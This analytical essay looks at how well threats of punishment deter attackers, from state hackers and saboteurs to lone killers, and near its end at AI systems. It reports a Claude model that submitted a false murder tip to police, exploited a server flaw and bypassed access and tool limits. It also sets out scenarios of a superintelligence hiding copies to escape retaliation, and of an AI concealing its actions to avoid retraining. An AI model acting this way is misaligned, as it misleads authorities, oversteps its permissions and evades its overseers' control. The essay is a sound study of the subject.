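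The evidence is far from conclusive, though. FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, over a year before the agreement. That timing fits the indictments, but Xi was also reorganizing the army and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect, which would have looked like a decline to FireEye.

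The restraint did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over the theft of technology. A sanction deters a state only while the state can avoid it by complying, and China may have concluded that it was being punished anyway.

The agreement also did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier in 2015 the United States had discovered the theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people, and officials suspected China. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that American spies would not have hesitated to do the same. Siebens and Pytlak write that governments generally avoid harsh penalties for espionage because they don't want to suffer the same penalties for their own. The United States knew, or thought it knew, who had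 stolen the records and could have done more, but it had reasons not to.

None of the five officers has appeared in an American court, though indictments occasionally lead to an arrest. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was trying to steal aviation secrets, was arrested in Belgium in 2018 and later sentenced to 20 years in prison in the United States. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024. The threat of arrest may keep other officers from taking holidays abroad, but that does very little harm to the government that gives their orders.

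### North Korea's thefts

The FBI has become much faster at identifying North Korean hackers. It took 25 days to blame North Korea for the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and five days for the February 2025 theft of about $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) reports that hackers robbed Binance, the world's largest exchange, on or about October 29, 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea about two days later.

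Attribution therefore improved as the stakes rose, as we would expect from Lindsay's argument, although practice must have helped too. But the thefts kept growing, so something other than anonymity is encouraging them. According to figures from the company Chainalysis, cited by Greig (2026) in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, losses from suspected North Korean hacks since 2021 exceed $13 billion. The average loss victims reported per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million five years later.

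North Korea denies the Binance theft. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026) quotes Kim Yo Jong, a senior party official and the leader's sister, accusing Washington of "blindly linking" her country to cybercrime. President Donald Trump also expressed doubt after the FBI's announcement. According to The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea* (2026), he told reporters that he was "not concerned", that nobody knew yet whether it was North Korea, and that if it was, "we'll talk to North Korea about it".

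South Korea hesitated as well. The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026) reports that a week after the FBI's statement, the State Department was urging governments to enforce existing sanctions. A South Korean official had said that Seoul had not begun discussing new ones because the circumstances of the theft were still unclear. Sakellariadis's *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that knowing who carried out a cyberattack is not enough to punish it, and that the time and knowledge needed for a fuller analysis discourage governments from relying on punishment. Seoul's caution fits that argument, but a government that does not want to act can also use doubt as an excuse.

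Even a determined government would have trouble finding a suitable punishment. North Korea has lived under heavy sanctions for years and trades almost nothing with the United States. The day before the theft, Washington had sanctioned ten more people and one more organization over a different North Korean fraud, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. Bombing a nuclear-armed country over stolen money would be extremely dangerous. The gain, $6.3 billion, is about a fifth of the North's annual income, which South Korea's central bank has put at roughly $30 billion.

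Taking the money back is more promising, because it reduces the thieves' gain and does not require hurting anyone. Greig reports that companies and investigators quickly froze about $3 billion. *US cracks down on North Korean cryptocurrency-theft scheme, recovers more Binance funds* (Geller, 2026) reports that American investigators obtained court orders in mid-November and recovered more.

But the loss may not fall on North Korea. Michael Barnhart, a researcher quoted by Greig, says the hackers immediately pass stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If the launderers pay a lump sum, a later freeze costs North Korea nothing on that batch. It could still lower the price of the next one, because a launderer who expects to lose half of what he buys should offer much less for it.

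In the Binance case, the main obstacle to punishment was that the attackers, though identified, were out of reach, so Siebens and Pytlak's emphasis on resolve fits it only partly. Resolve worked with China in 2015 because China sold a great deal to the United States and had a state visit to protect. The nearest equivalent for North Korea would be pressure on the Chinese banks and brokers that handle the money. Washington could apply that pressure but would risk a quarrel with Beijing, so some lack of will is also involved.

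### Sabotage in Europe

Russia appears to use hired agents in a similar way. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a railway line in Poland. Ciobanu (2025), in *Ukrainians working for Russia suspected in railway blast, Poland says*, reports that within days the authorities suspected two Ukrainian citizens working for Russia. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said both had already left for Belarus, a Russian ally. Poland closed the last Russian consulate on its territory, which inconvenienced Moscow but was unlikely to deter it.

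Police sometimes catch the suspects. Großwald's *Romania's SRI Ties the 14 September Carfil Fire in Brașov* (2026) describes a fire next to a Romanian defense plant that the country's intelligence service linked to a network coordinated from Russia. Six weeks after the fire, Germany was holding two suspects and Poland one. Still, if replacing a saboteur costs $5,000, his arrest costs the people who hired him that amount and causes some delay. Long prison sentences could make recruits scarcer and more expensive, but only if potential recruits know about them.

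These responses have not ended the campaign. The News International's *Europe facing growing Russian sabotage threat as attacks surge, report warns* (2026) summarizes a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research group, which counted 16 percent more suspected Russian incidents than a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from police looking harder, and not every suspicious fire is Russian. Euronews' *Germany investigates 'disruption' at electricity substation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Germany was investigating a "deliberate act" at a substation near Cologne. Russia would be an obvious suspect, but the attackers could also be left-wing extremists, who had claimed an arson attack that blacked out part of Berlin that January.

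European governments could punish Russia more severely than by closing consulates. They hold back partly because they fear escalation with a nuclear power, and partly because they have already imposed many of their available sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. Those sanctions don't deter Russia from burning another warehouse if it expects them to continue regardless.

The institute thinks the sabotage aims to weaken European support for Ukraine. Blagden's approach suggests that governments could respond by announcing that every attack will increase that support by a fixed amount, which would not require them to prove who was responsible. But the promise would deter only if the extra aid depended on an attack, and Ukraine needs the aid either way. It would also give anyone who wanted more aid for Ukraine a reason to stage an attack.

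### Attacks that never happened

No state has given a nuclear weapon to terrorists, and no cyberattack has devastated a great power. This doesn't prove that deterrence worked, because the record would be the same if no government had ever wanted to do these things. Blagden notes that the best measure of deterrence is the attacks that governments considered and rejected, which nobody can observe.

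Years without a nuclear handover are some evidence that deterrence works, but weaker evidence than people tend to think. Suppose the chance of a handover each year would be 2 percent without deterrence and 0.2 percent with effective deterrence. The chance of going thirty years without a handover would then be 55 percent without deterrence and 94 percent with it. After thirty such years, someone who began with even odds that deterrence was working should put the probability at about 63 percent. Adams's data on wars between great powers has a similar weakness, since few states have had nuclear weapons.

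The more informative cases are those where the threat of punishment changes and the temptation to attack stays about the same, as happened with Chinese hackers between 2013 and 2015. Such cases are rare, and governments seldom change only one thing at a time.

Deterrence can still work against severe attacks even when small ones are constant. North Korea attacked Sony although the United States was far stronger and could identify it. Blagden calls that attack rudimentary and argues that it reveals little about severe ones, because as the damage rises, the victim's resolve grows and fewer suspects are capable of the attack. Suppose a minor intrusion gains the attacker 1 and carries a 10 percent chance of losing 5 to punishment. The expected loss is 0.5, so the attack is worthwhile. If a devastating attack would gain 20 but carry a 60 percent chance of losing 1,000, the expected loss is 600,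 which would deter the same government even if it carried out minor intrusions every week.

Frequent small attacks can be a sign that the threat of retaliation is deterring large ones. Siebens and Pytlak observe that most hostile cyber operations are designed to avoid provoking retaliation. A government that hires amateurs to burn warehouses when it has missiles that could destroy them presumably fears the response to a missile strike.

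Small attacks can still kill many people by accident. Someone who only means to damage a railway may derail a passenger train. The International Institute for Strategic Studies fears that the sabotage in Europe could end in mass casualties. In July 2024, parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at cargo depots in Germany, Britain and Poland. If one had ignited in the air, it could have brought down a plane.

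The New York Times reported in January 2025 that American officials had concluded that Russia was behind the parcels and was planning to put similar ones on flights to the United States. The officials sent a warning to President Vladimir Putin, and the fires stopped, at least for a while. Outsiders rarely get stronger evidence that a government was deterred from a larger attack. But in May 2025 German prosecutors announced three arrests over a suspected Russian plan to send exploding parcels from Germany to Ukraine. If the American warning worked, it may have protected only the United States.

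## Attackers who stay hidden or do not fear punishment

Vladimir Putin had a government to protect when he received the American warning about the parcels. Other attackers may have no such reason to hold back. They may expect nobody to find them, which makes *p* small in the condition *p* × *C* > *G*, or they may not mind being found, which makes *C* small.

### Seventeen years of bombs

Between 1978 and 1995 Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor living alone in a Montana cabin, mailed or planted 16 bombs that killed three people and injured about two dozen. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008), a short history of the case, describes a task force that grew to more than 150 full-time staff. They examined every piece of the bombs they could recover and studied the victims' lives, but learned little from either and weren't sure that the bomber was a man. Kaczynski built his bombs from scrap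 that anyone could find, and he left false clues. He chose his victims through library research, so nothing connected him to them.

Kaczynski's own writing eventually led to his capture. In 1995 he offered to stop mailing bombs if newspapers published his 35,000-word essay against modern technology. The FBI supported publication in the hope that a reader would recognize the author, and thousands of people suggested suspects. One of them was his younger brother David, who handed over old letters that matched the essay's language. Agents arrested Kaczynski on April 3, 1996, and found another bomb in his cabin, ready to mail.

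Kaczynski was arrested once in 16 bombings, a risk of about 6 percent per bomb. At that risk, a bomber would still have gone ahead even if he thought prison was ten times as bad as a successful bombing was good. Kaczynski could not have known the risk when he started, but every year without an arrest must have made it seem lower.

It is less clear that Kaczynski attacked because he could stay anonymous. A government psychiatrist examined him before his trial and read his private writings. The resulting report, *Forensic Evaluation* (Johnson, 1998), quotes him as saying that in his student years he had fantasies of revenge but could not have committed even a minor crime, because his fear of being caught was "all out of proportion to the actual danger". In 1966 he decided that he no longer cared about consequences. He first thought of killing someone he hated and then himself, but resolved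 instead to make some effort to avoid detection "so that I can kill again". In journal excerpts printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski's Journal*, he expected to be caught eventually and hoped not to be alive when it happened.

So Kaczynski hid mainly to keep killing, and a higher chance of arrest might have mattered less to him than to a burglar. But the risk of arrest may have deterred him once. In February 1987 a witness saw him placing a bomb outside a shop in Salt Lake City, the police circulated a sketch, and he did not attack again for six years. The sketch may have frightened him, or he may have spent the time building better bombs. According to EBSCO's biography, the reasons for the pause are unknown.

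### More attackers than investigators

Kaczynski stayed hidden from a large team that was looking only for him. An attacker can also stay hidden because there are too many other attackers to investigate.

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers use software that security testers developed to find weaknesses by letting an AI model probe a network and break into it. They combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. On December 5 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of such campaigns worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) *FBI issues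 new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) notes that the FBI announced no arrests or charges and named nobody responsible.

Two months is too short to conclude that nobody will face charges, since American prosecutors took 32 months to charge the Russian officers behind the Olympics attack. But the published evidence is not very promising. Although the NCSC considers these attacks noisy and easy to detect, what victims notice mostly identifies the tool rather than the attacker. The FBI's notice lists signs of ARTEX, a freely available program of this kind, including the word "artex" in its network traffic. The FBI also lists about 100 internet addresses but warns that some may since have passed to harmless users. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX, so finding it on a network does little to narrow down the suspects.

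The number of suspects is hard to estimate. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, some of which belong to researchers and security testers. Suppose one in ten belongs to an attacker, for a total of 843 attackers. If a country has 20 teams of investigators and each case takes a team a month, they can investigate 240 attackers a year, or 28 percent of the total. If the number of attackers grows tenfold, that share falls below 3 percent.

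Each additional attacker therefore makes the others a little safer, which may attract still more. The others are safer because investigators run out of time, which would happen even if the evidence against each attacker were good. Attackers also embolden one another in Baliga and colleagues' model, but because a more aggressive attacker draws suspicion away from the rest.

The NCSC thinks that ordinary security practices would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. An organization that fixes its known weaknesses doesn't need to know which of several thousand strangers was testing them. The same attackers would be far more dangerous if they had a weapon that nobody could block.

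### People who die in their attacks

Suicide attackers are the clearest case of people whom the threat of prison cannot stop. Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, searched a database of world news for every suicide attack between 1980 and 2001, excluding those ordered by governments, and found 188. Not counting September 11, they killed an average of 13 people each, compared with fewer than one for terrorist incidents as a whole. An attacker who doesn't need to escape can get closer to the target.

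The University of Chicago project that Pape founded (CPOST) later extended the count. It reached 4,814 attacks in more than 40 countries between 1982 and September 2015, according to the CORGIS Dataset Project, a teaching collection that includes the data. CPOST's *The Database on Suicide Attacks (DSAT)* treats an attack as confirmed only if it has at least two independent sources. Other researchers get different totals. For 2014, UChicago News' *Chicago Project on Security & Terrorism creates first annual report* gives 504 attacks, while *Suicide Attacks in 2014* (Schweitzer, Levin and Yogev, 2015), written for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Israel, gives 592.

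The number of suicide attacks changes sharply from year to year. Schweitzer and colleagues found that attacks nearly doubled between 2013 and 2014, and Pape attributed the increase in his own count to Iraq alone. After 2016 the number fell, and the INSS's *Suicide Attacks Worldwide in 2021* (2022) describes a continuing decline. Pakistan had 29 suicide attacks in 2023 and 17 in 2024, according to The News' *Suicide attacks drop in Pakistan despite rise in overall militant violence* (2024). It had 13 in the first half of 2025, according to Yousafzai's *79 suicide attacks in over four years claimed 690 lives*. Human nature cannot have changed that quickly. The number of suicide attackers seems to depend heavily on wars and on organizations that recruit them, so it is risky to treat the undeterrable as a fixed fraction of humanity, such as Bostrom's one in a million.

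Pape classed 179 of the 188 attacks he studied as parts of organized campaigns and nine as isolated. That is only mildly reassuring about lone attackers, because his definition excludes people who expect the police to kill them. His example is Baruch Goldstein, who left a note saying he didn't expect to return and then shot worshippers in Hebron in 1994 until survivors killed him. Pape thought such cases too rare to affect his findings about terrorist groups, but they are common among people who attack alone.

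### Mass shooters

American police identify nearly every public mass shooter, usually within hours, and arrest or kill those who do not kill themselves. Anyone who wants to survive is almost certain to be punished, but this does not deter everyone.

In a study for the FBI, J. Pete Blair and Katherine Schweit counted 160 "active shooter" incidents between 2000 and 2013. They included incidents in which someone was killing or trying to kill people in a populated place, but left out gang and drug violence. The shooter committed suicide in 64 of the incidents, or 40 percent, and police killed some of the other shooters.

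More public mass shooters intend to die than kill themselves. Jillian Peterson and James Densley, who run a research center, the Violence Project, compiled life histories of 172 people who carried out public mass shootings between 1966 and 2019 in which at least four victims died. They judged that 30 percent were suicidal before the attack and another 39 percent during it. Researchers have to infer this from notes, messages and interviews with people who knew the shooter, so the figures are less certain than a count of deaths.

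A suicidal shooter may dread prison, but he can avoid it by dying. No punishment a court threatens can therefore deter him more than the prospect of death does, and death doesn't deter someone who already wants to die. The remaining 31 percent apparently wanted to live and attacked anyway, perhaps because they were too angry to think ahead.

### Why these counts cannot give the undeterrable share

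All of these researchers started from attacks that happened, so their data include no one who considered an attack but gave it up for fear of prison.

| Source | Who is counted | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Pape and the Chicago database | Attackers who killed themselves while trying to kill others | Anyone who expected someone else to kill him, and attackers sent by governments |
| Blair and Schweit | People who shot, or tried to shoot, others in a populated place | Gang and drug shootings, and plots that police stopped early |
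| Peterson and Densley | Shooters in public attacks with at least four deaths | Shooters whose victims mostly survived |

We cannot tell from the number of attackers what share of would-be attackers were deterred by fear of punishment. *Global Suicide Terrorism Hits Record High in 2016* (Security Magazine, 2017) reports that the INSS counted 800 suicide attackers in 2016. If fear of punishment held back another 800 people that year, half of all would-be attackers were undeterred. If it held back 80,000, about 1 percent were undeterred.

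Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008) criticized Pape's conclusions in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*. His data contain only groups that used suicide attacks, so they can't show whether foreign occupation makes a group more likely to use them. He would also have needed data on groups that faced an occupation but did not use suicide attacks.

The 800, about one in 9 million of the world's population, are also a poor estimate of how many people cannot be deterred. Others may have been equally willing but had no weapon or were in prison. Some of the 800 may not have been willing at all. The Nigerian group Boko Haram, for instance, has forced kidnapped girls to carry bombs.

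These counts can miss people who were deterred, as Kaczynski was in 1965. He wanted to kill, but fear of punishment stopped him, so no database would have included him. By the end of 1966 he no longer cared about punishment, although the police had not changed.

### A group that police already suspected

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains on March 20, 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. Aum was easy to find, with about 10,000 followers in Japan and a large compound near Mount Fuji. That January, a newspaper had reported that police had detected sarin residues near the compound.

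Aum's members behaved like people who wanted to survive, although people often cite the group as proof that fanatics ignore punishment. The five men who punctured the bags of sarin had drivers waiting outside the stations, and the group had given them an antidote.

Aum's earlier crimes may have taught its leaders that punishment was unlikely. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer who was helping families sue the group, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 they released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police had charged no member with either crime by the time of the subway attack. After Matsumoto, police wrongly focused on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local man whose wife had been badly poisoned. A year before Matsumoto, Aum had also sprayed a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Neighbors complained only about the smell, and the attack went undetected.

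By March 1995, however, its leaders expected a police raid within days, and they chose trains that met near the government ministries, hoping to disrupt the raid. Police still raided the compound two days after the attack. A leader who already expected to hang for murder had little more to lose. If he thought he had a 90 percent chance of execution without the attack and 95 percent with it, only the extra 5 percentage points could deter him. The same subtraction sets the cutoff in Baliga and colleagues' model. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

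Closing in on a dangerous group can provoke the attack police are trying to prevent. Offering a lighter sentence to members who surrender before an attack would restore some reason to hold back, though it may not have swayed Asahara, who preached that the end of the world was near.

### Threatening the cause

After September 11, many people doubted that deterrence could work against terrorists. A 2002 RAND report, quoted in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, called the idea of deterrence "both too limiting and too naïve" for the war on terrorism. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) summarize the case for this view in *Deterring Terrorism*: terrorists are irrational, they value their political ends above anything a state could threaten, and nobody can find them.

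Trager and Zagorcheva answer that a state can threaten the group's political goals. If an attack would set independence back by ten years, a man willing to die for an independent homeland has a reason not to carry it out, and his leaders have a reason not to send him. Darnell, in *Deterrence in Counter Terrorism*, quotes their two conditions for deterrence, which are that the group must understand the threat and that calculations of cost and benefit must sufficiently influence what it does.

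Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which fought for self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines. The Front could hope for a negotiated settlement, which working with al-Qaeda would have put at risk. They argue that governments could deter such a group from cooperating with al-Qaeda, and perhaps even press it to inform on al-Qaeda's agents, whereas attacking every armed group at once would give them a common enemy. The Front signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leaders later governed a self-ruling region. This fits the argument, although the Front might have avoided al-Qaeda for reasons other than deterrence.

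Pape's evidence also offers some support, though it mainly shows that groups responded to what they could gain. Of the 11 suicide campaigns that had ended by 2001, six ended with some concession from the target, such as a partial withdrawal or the release of a leader. Groups often announced a cease-fire and mostly kept to it for months. One Hamas leader said in 1995 that "we must calculate the benefit and cost" of further operations. Pape thought terrorists had learned from the concessions that suicide attacks work, and he recommended better border defenses and other domestic security, which is deterrence by denial.

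Threatening to harm an attacker's cause does little to deter someone who has no cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Unrepentant Unabomber Gets 4 Life Sentences* quotes a journal passage in which Kaczynski wrote that his motive was "personal revenge" and that he claimed no philosophical justification. He may not have been entirely honest with himself, since he later bargained to get his philosophy into print. He also worried that people would dismiss him as a "sickie" after his arrest. A government might in theory have threatened his reputation, but it can't control what the public thinks of a stranger's essay, and it did not know whom to threaten.

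Fame is a more common aim among lone attackers. If a shooter wants everyone to know his name, news outlets can lower *G* by leaving it out of their coverage. This helps only if most outlets agree to do it, and it has no effect on an attacker whose aim is the killing itself.

### Threatening the people who help

Most attackers depend on people who are less committed than they are. *Global Counterterrorism* points out that terrorist groups have to recruit, train, arm and fund their followers, and that each of these activities gives a government a chance to penalize the people involved. A suicide bomber may not fear prison, but the banker who moves the money and the official who sells a false passport usually do.

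The effect can be large when a plot needs several such people. Suppose it needs five helpers and the threat of punishment gives each a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five agree is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the threat stops about two thirds of plots even if it deters no bombers. In practice the organizer will look for helpers who are unlikely to refuse and may replace one who does, but searching for a replacement takes time and gives another person the chance to call the police.

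Threatening to punish helpers cannot stop an attacker who needs no help. Kaczynski came close to working alone. He told no one about the bombs, used scrap that no seller could have found suspicious, and by his own estimate lived on less than $400 a year. His parents sent him a small allowance, and his brother had bought the land for the cabin with him, but they had no idea what they were supporting. A threat can influence only helpers who know, or could reasonably find out, what they are helping with.

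Software can also replace accomplices. The AI tools that appeared in 2026 automate much of a cyberattack, from the first scan to the theft of data, though people still choose the targets. Someone who once needed a skilled partner may now manage alone, leaving police no partner to arrest or turn into an informant. Threatening the supplier works poorly once a program has spread. After October 8, the program ARTEX was no longer available on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. ThreatRoundup relays a count of 8,427 control panels, of which 7,596, or 90 percent, first appeared after that date. Threats work better against people who illegally resell access to commercial AI models, since they are useful to attackers only while they stay in business.

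A biological attacker would fall somewhere between these cases. He can't make a pathogen from scrap metal, so making careless suppliers liable, as Shavell's analysis suggests, can hinder him even if he works alone and expects to die. That liability wouldn't help if he already worked in a laboratory that had everything he needed, as the FBI believed of the man it blamed for the anthrax letters.

### Punishing relatives and neighbors

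An attacker who does not fear for himself may still fear for his family, and governments have sometimes tried to use this. Israel has often demolished the homes of Palestinian attackers, including homes where only their relatives remained. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor found in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015) that suicide attacks fell immediately after these demolitions, but the effect faded over time. Attacks increased after Israel demolished houses merely because of their location. In 2005, an Israeli military committee recommended ending punitive demolitions, and the army stopped them for several years before resuming.

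The moral objection does not depend on these results, because the attacker's mother has done nothing wrong and destroying her house makes her suffer to influence someone else. The Fourth Geneva Convention bans collective penalties and forbids punishing the people it protects for offenses they did not personally commit.

No threat works every time, and whenever this one failed, the state would have to punish innocent people or show that it had been bluffing. A defender of the practice might argue that a threat harms nobody when it works, and that saving thousands of lives would justify ruining a few houses. But a weapon that could kill millions would create enormous pressure to threaten whole towns, and the people who carry out such attacks are the least likely to be deterred.

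Punishing attackers' families also has a practical drawback, because it discourages relatives from reporting them. Relatives are often the first to suspect an attacker, and they report him only if they trust what will happen next. A team of 150 people failed to find Ted Kaczynski, but his brother David recognized him from his writing. If the law had punished bombers' families, David would have had a strong reason to burn his brother's letters.

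Some measures avoid most of this. Pape notes that suicide attackers' families often receive money from the group or its supporters. Blocking those payments removes a reward for murder, which is very different from taking away a house. Threatening a political cause is harder to judge. If a government delays self-rule for a whole region after an attack by one faction, everyone there is punished, including people who voted against the faction. Trager and Zagorcheva's approach is easier to defend when the penalty falls on the group itself, for example by excluding its leaders from negotiations.

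### Where punishment has no hold

How a threat of punishment can deter an attack depends on whether the attacker has the skill to work alone, whether he actually does, and what he wants.

| Attacker | What a threat of punishment can act on |
|---|---|
| Skilled and alone, and wants to stay alive and free | His own fear, if he thinks investigators can find him |
| Willing to die, in a group with a political aim | The group's aim, and leaders who want to achieve it |
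| Willing to die and alone, but short of skills or materials | Suppliers and helpers who could recognize the danger |
| Skilled, equipped and alone, and wants revenge or deaths more than life | Nothing |

Better forensics can strengthen the threat of punishment against attackers in the first row. But the threat does not deter a skilled lone attacker in that row who rightly believes nobody will ever trace him, however much he fears prison. For attackers in the last row, even perfect attribution does not deter the attack, and afterwards it helps only if the attacker would have struck again.

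People in the last row have so far done limited damage, mainly because the weapons they could get were weak. Kaczynski was brilliant, solitary and full of hatred, but he killed three people in 17 years. Aum had trained scientists and plenty of money, but the anthrax it sprayed over Tokyo made nobody ill. If a technology made mass killing easy enough for one person with ordinary training, people now in the third row would move into the last one even if their motives stayed the same.

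## Arguments about AI attackers and interstellar distances

An AI system acting on its own might be impossible to deter, because it could be skilled, need no helpers and have no fear of prison. A civilization around another star might be too far away to punish. Nobody has observed a war started by an AI system or an interstellar war, so what people have written about them is argument. The only direct evidence is a short record of misbehavior by current AI systems.

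### Peace among many powers

After an IRA bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in a Brighton hotel in 1984, the group told her that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. In 2009 one of them, Richard Bejtlich, described the reverse, an "intruder's dilemma" in which someone who breaks into a network has to hide every trace because the defender needs to notice only one.

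A hopeful argument extends this to whole societies, including ones with very capable AI. It holds that many powers could live in peace with no government above them if would-be attackers expected the others to detect and punish them. The argument needs roughly four conditions:

1. Most of the powers calculate, and care what happens to them.
2. An attacker expects the others to find out who did it, and this becomes more likely as attacks get larger or more frequent.
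3. The attacker would then lose more than the attack gains, counting lost trade and trust.
4. Enough powers cooperate that a few spiteful ones cannot push the rest into striking first.

The second condition goes beyond *p* × *C* > *G* by requiring *p* to increase with the size of the attack. This is plausible when large attacks need many people, any of whom might talk. If each has a 2 percent chance of exposing the plan, a plot of 10 people has an 18 percent chance of exposure and a plot of 100 has an 87 percent chance.

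But *p* can't rise above 100 percent, while the gain can keep growing. Suppose a plot gains the attacker 1 for each person in it, and the punishment if exposed is 100. With 50 people, the expected punishment is 64, which exceeds the gain of 50 and is enough to deter the attacker. With 100 people, it is 87, which is less than the gain of 100. Rising detection is therefore most effective against small and medium attacks. An attack that put the attacker in control of everything would also remove whoever was supposed to punish the attacker.

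One person can carry out some very harmful attacks, such as releasing a pathogen, so the scale of the harm would not help anyone find the attacker.

### A superintelligence with somewhere to hide

Critics reply that the argument fails once someone builds a superintelligence, in the older sense of an AI far more capable than any human. Its victims might not survive the attack, or might be unable to reach the attacker. A superintelligence could first hide factories and copies of itself underground or in space, where machines could build more machines and its forces would grow exponentially. It could then strike as soon as it had a weapon nobody else understood. It would have little to fear from retaliation, because some of its copies would survive.

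An AI attacker would also need no human accomplices, which may be the most serious problem for the hopeful argument. In the example above, larger plots were more likely to be detected only because they needed more people, and copies of a single AI system might never inform on each other.

Hiding is less one-sided than the reply suggests. Rockets are easy to see, and factories use energy and give off heat, so rivals might notice an attacker's preparations. A rival superintelligence could also hide its own forces, as nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines, and the attacker could not be sure of destroying them. People in cities cannot hide this way, so two AI systems might both survive a war that killed most of humanity.

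The outcome depends partly on timing. *The polarity problem* examines whether the future will contain one superintelligence or several, using models based on three quantities: how long an attacker takes to develop an attack, how long the defender takes to develop a defense, and how far the defender lags behind. If the attack takes ten months and the defense eight, a defender that starts one month late is ready in time, but one that starts four months late is exposed for two months. Nobody knows the real values, so the reply describes a possible outcome but gives little idea how likely it is.

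An unfamiliar weapon would also be harder to trace, since investigators would have no samples to compare it with. But only a few systems could have built it, so there would be few suspects. Reaching the culprit would probably be harder than identifying it.

The critics accept that threats of punishment might keep the peace among less capable systems, which might then agree to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Enforcing that agreement would require inspections before any attack. So the reply, if right, supports preventive surveillance, though of large computing centers and not necessarily of people.

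### Punishing an attacker that has copies

People could threaten to delete one running copy of an AI system, delete every copy, retrain it or restrict what it may do. Whether any of these threats would deter the system depends on its goals. If its goal is some result in the world and 1,000 copies are working toward it, deleting one copy removes about a thousandth of the effort. Deleting all of them could end the effort, so that threat might be serious, like a threat to a terrorist group's cause, but the defender would have to find every copy.

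A system with no goals beyond its current task has nothing to lose from what happens to it later, so its *C* is zero.

Retraining differs from punishment because it changes how the system behaves whether or not the system feared it. A system that wanted to keep its current aims might fear retraining, but that fear could lead it to hide what it had done as easily as to behave well.

### Tying an agent to its owner

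If a threat cannot influence the machine, it might influence whoever is responsible for it, provided investigators can find that person. Finding them is a problem mainly with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending messages or making purchases on someone's behalf. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards for agents, describes them as short-lived and replaceable, unlike the persistent human users that login systems are designed for. The usual solution is to give each running agent a digital certificate that cryptographically links the agent to the person or organization it acts for.

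*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes a fuller system with three parts. Identity binding links an agent's actions to an existing legal identity, because agents are not legal entities themselves. For example, an agent's internet phone calls could carry the identity of the person who controls the agent, which would help police trace scams. Certification would give some assurance about how the agent behaves, and an agent ID would hold this information in one place.

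The owner's identity would not have to be public. It could stay sealed until a court needed it, which would suit retrospective investigations well. Alternatively, a website could receive only confirmation that a real person is responsible.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a working prototype that verifies the operator's identity with a biometric check and manages identities on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. A cryptographic proof then shows that the program that ran was the one the operator registered, so nobody can substitute different code under a trusted name.

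Agent ID schemes work only where someone turns away agents that have no ID. A bank can do that, but a hospital with an unfixed flaw in its network can't, because an intruder who exploits the flaw never requests access. Like the protocols that catch covert adversaries, agent IDs produce evidence about participants who have to join. An attacker running a downloaded model would leave the ID off or steal someone else's.

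The owner may also not have wanted the agent to do what it did. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that binding can be useful even when the owner is not fully responsible. An owner who expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to supervise it. Shavell made the same argument about employers and employees.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was having its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, although it had none.

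Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about it on October 7. That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In further cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It suspended live internet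 access in its internal evaluations, which is a form of denial.

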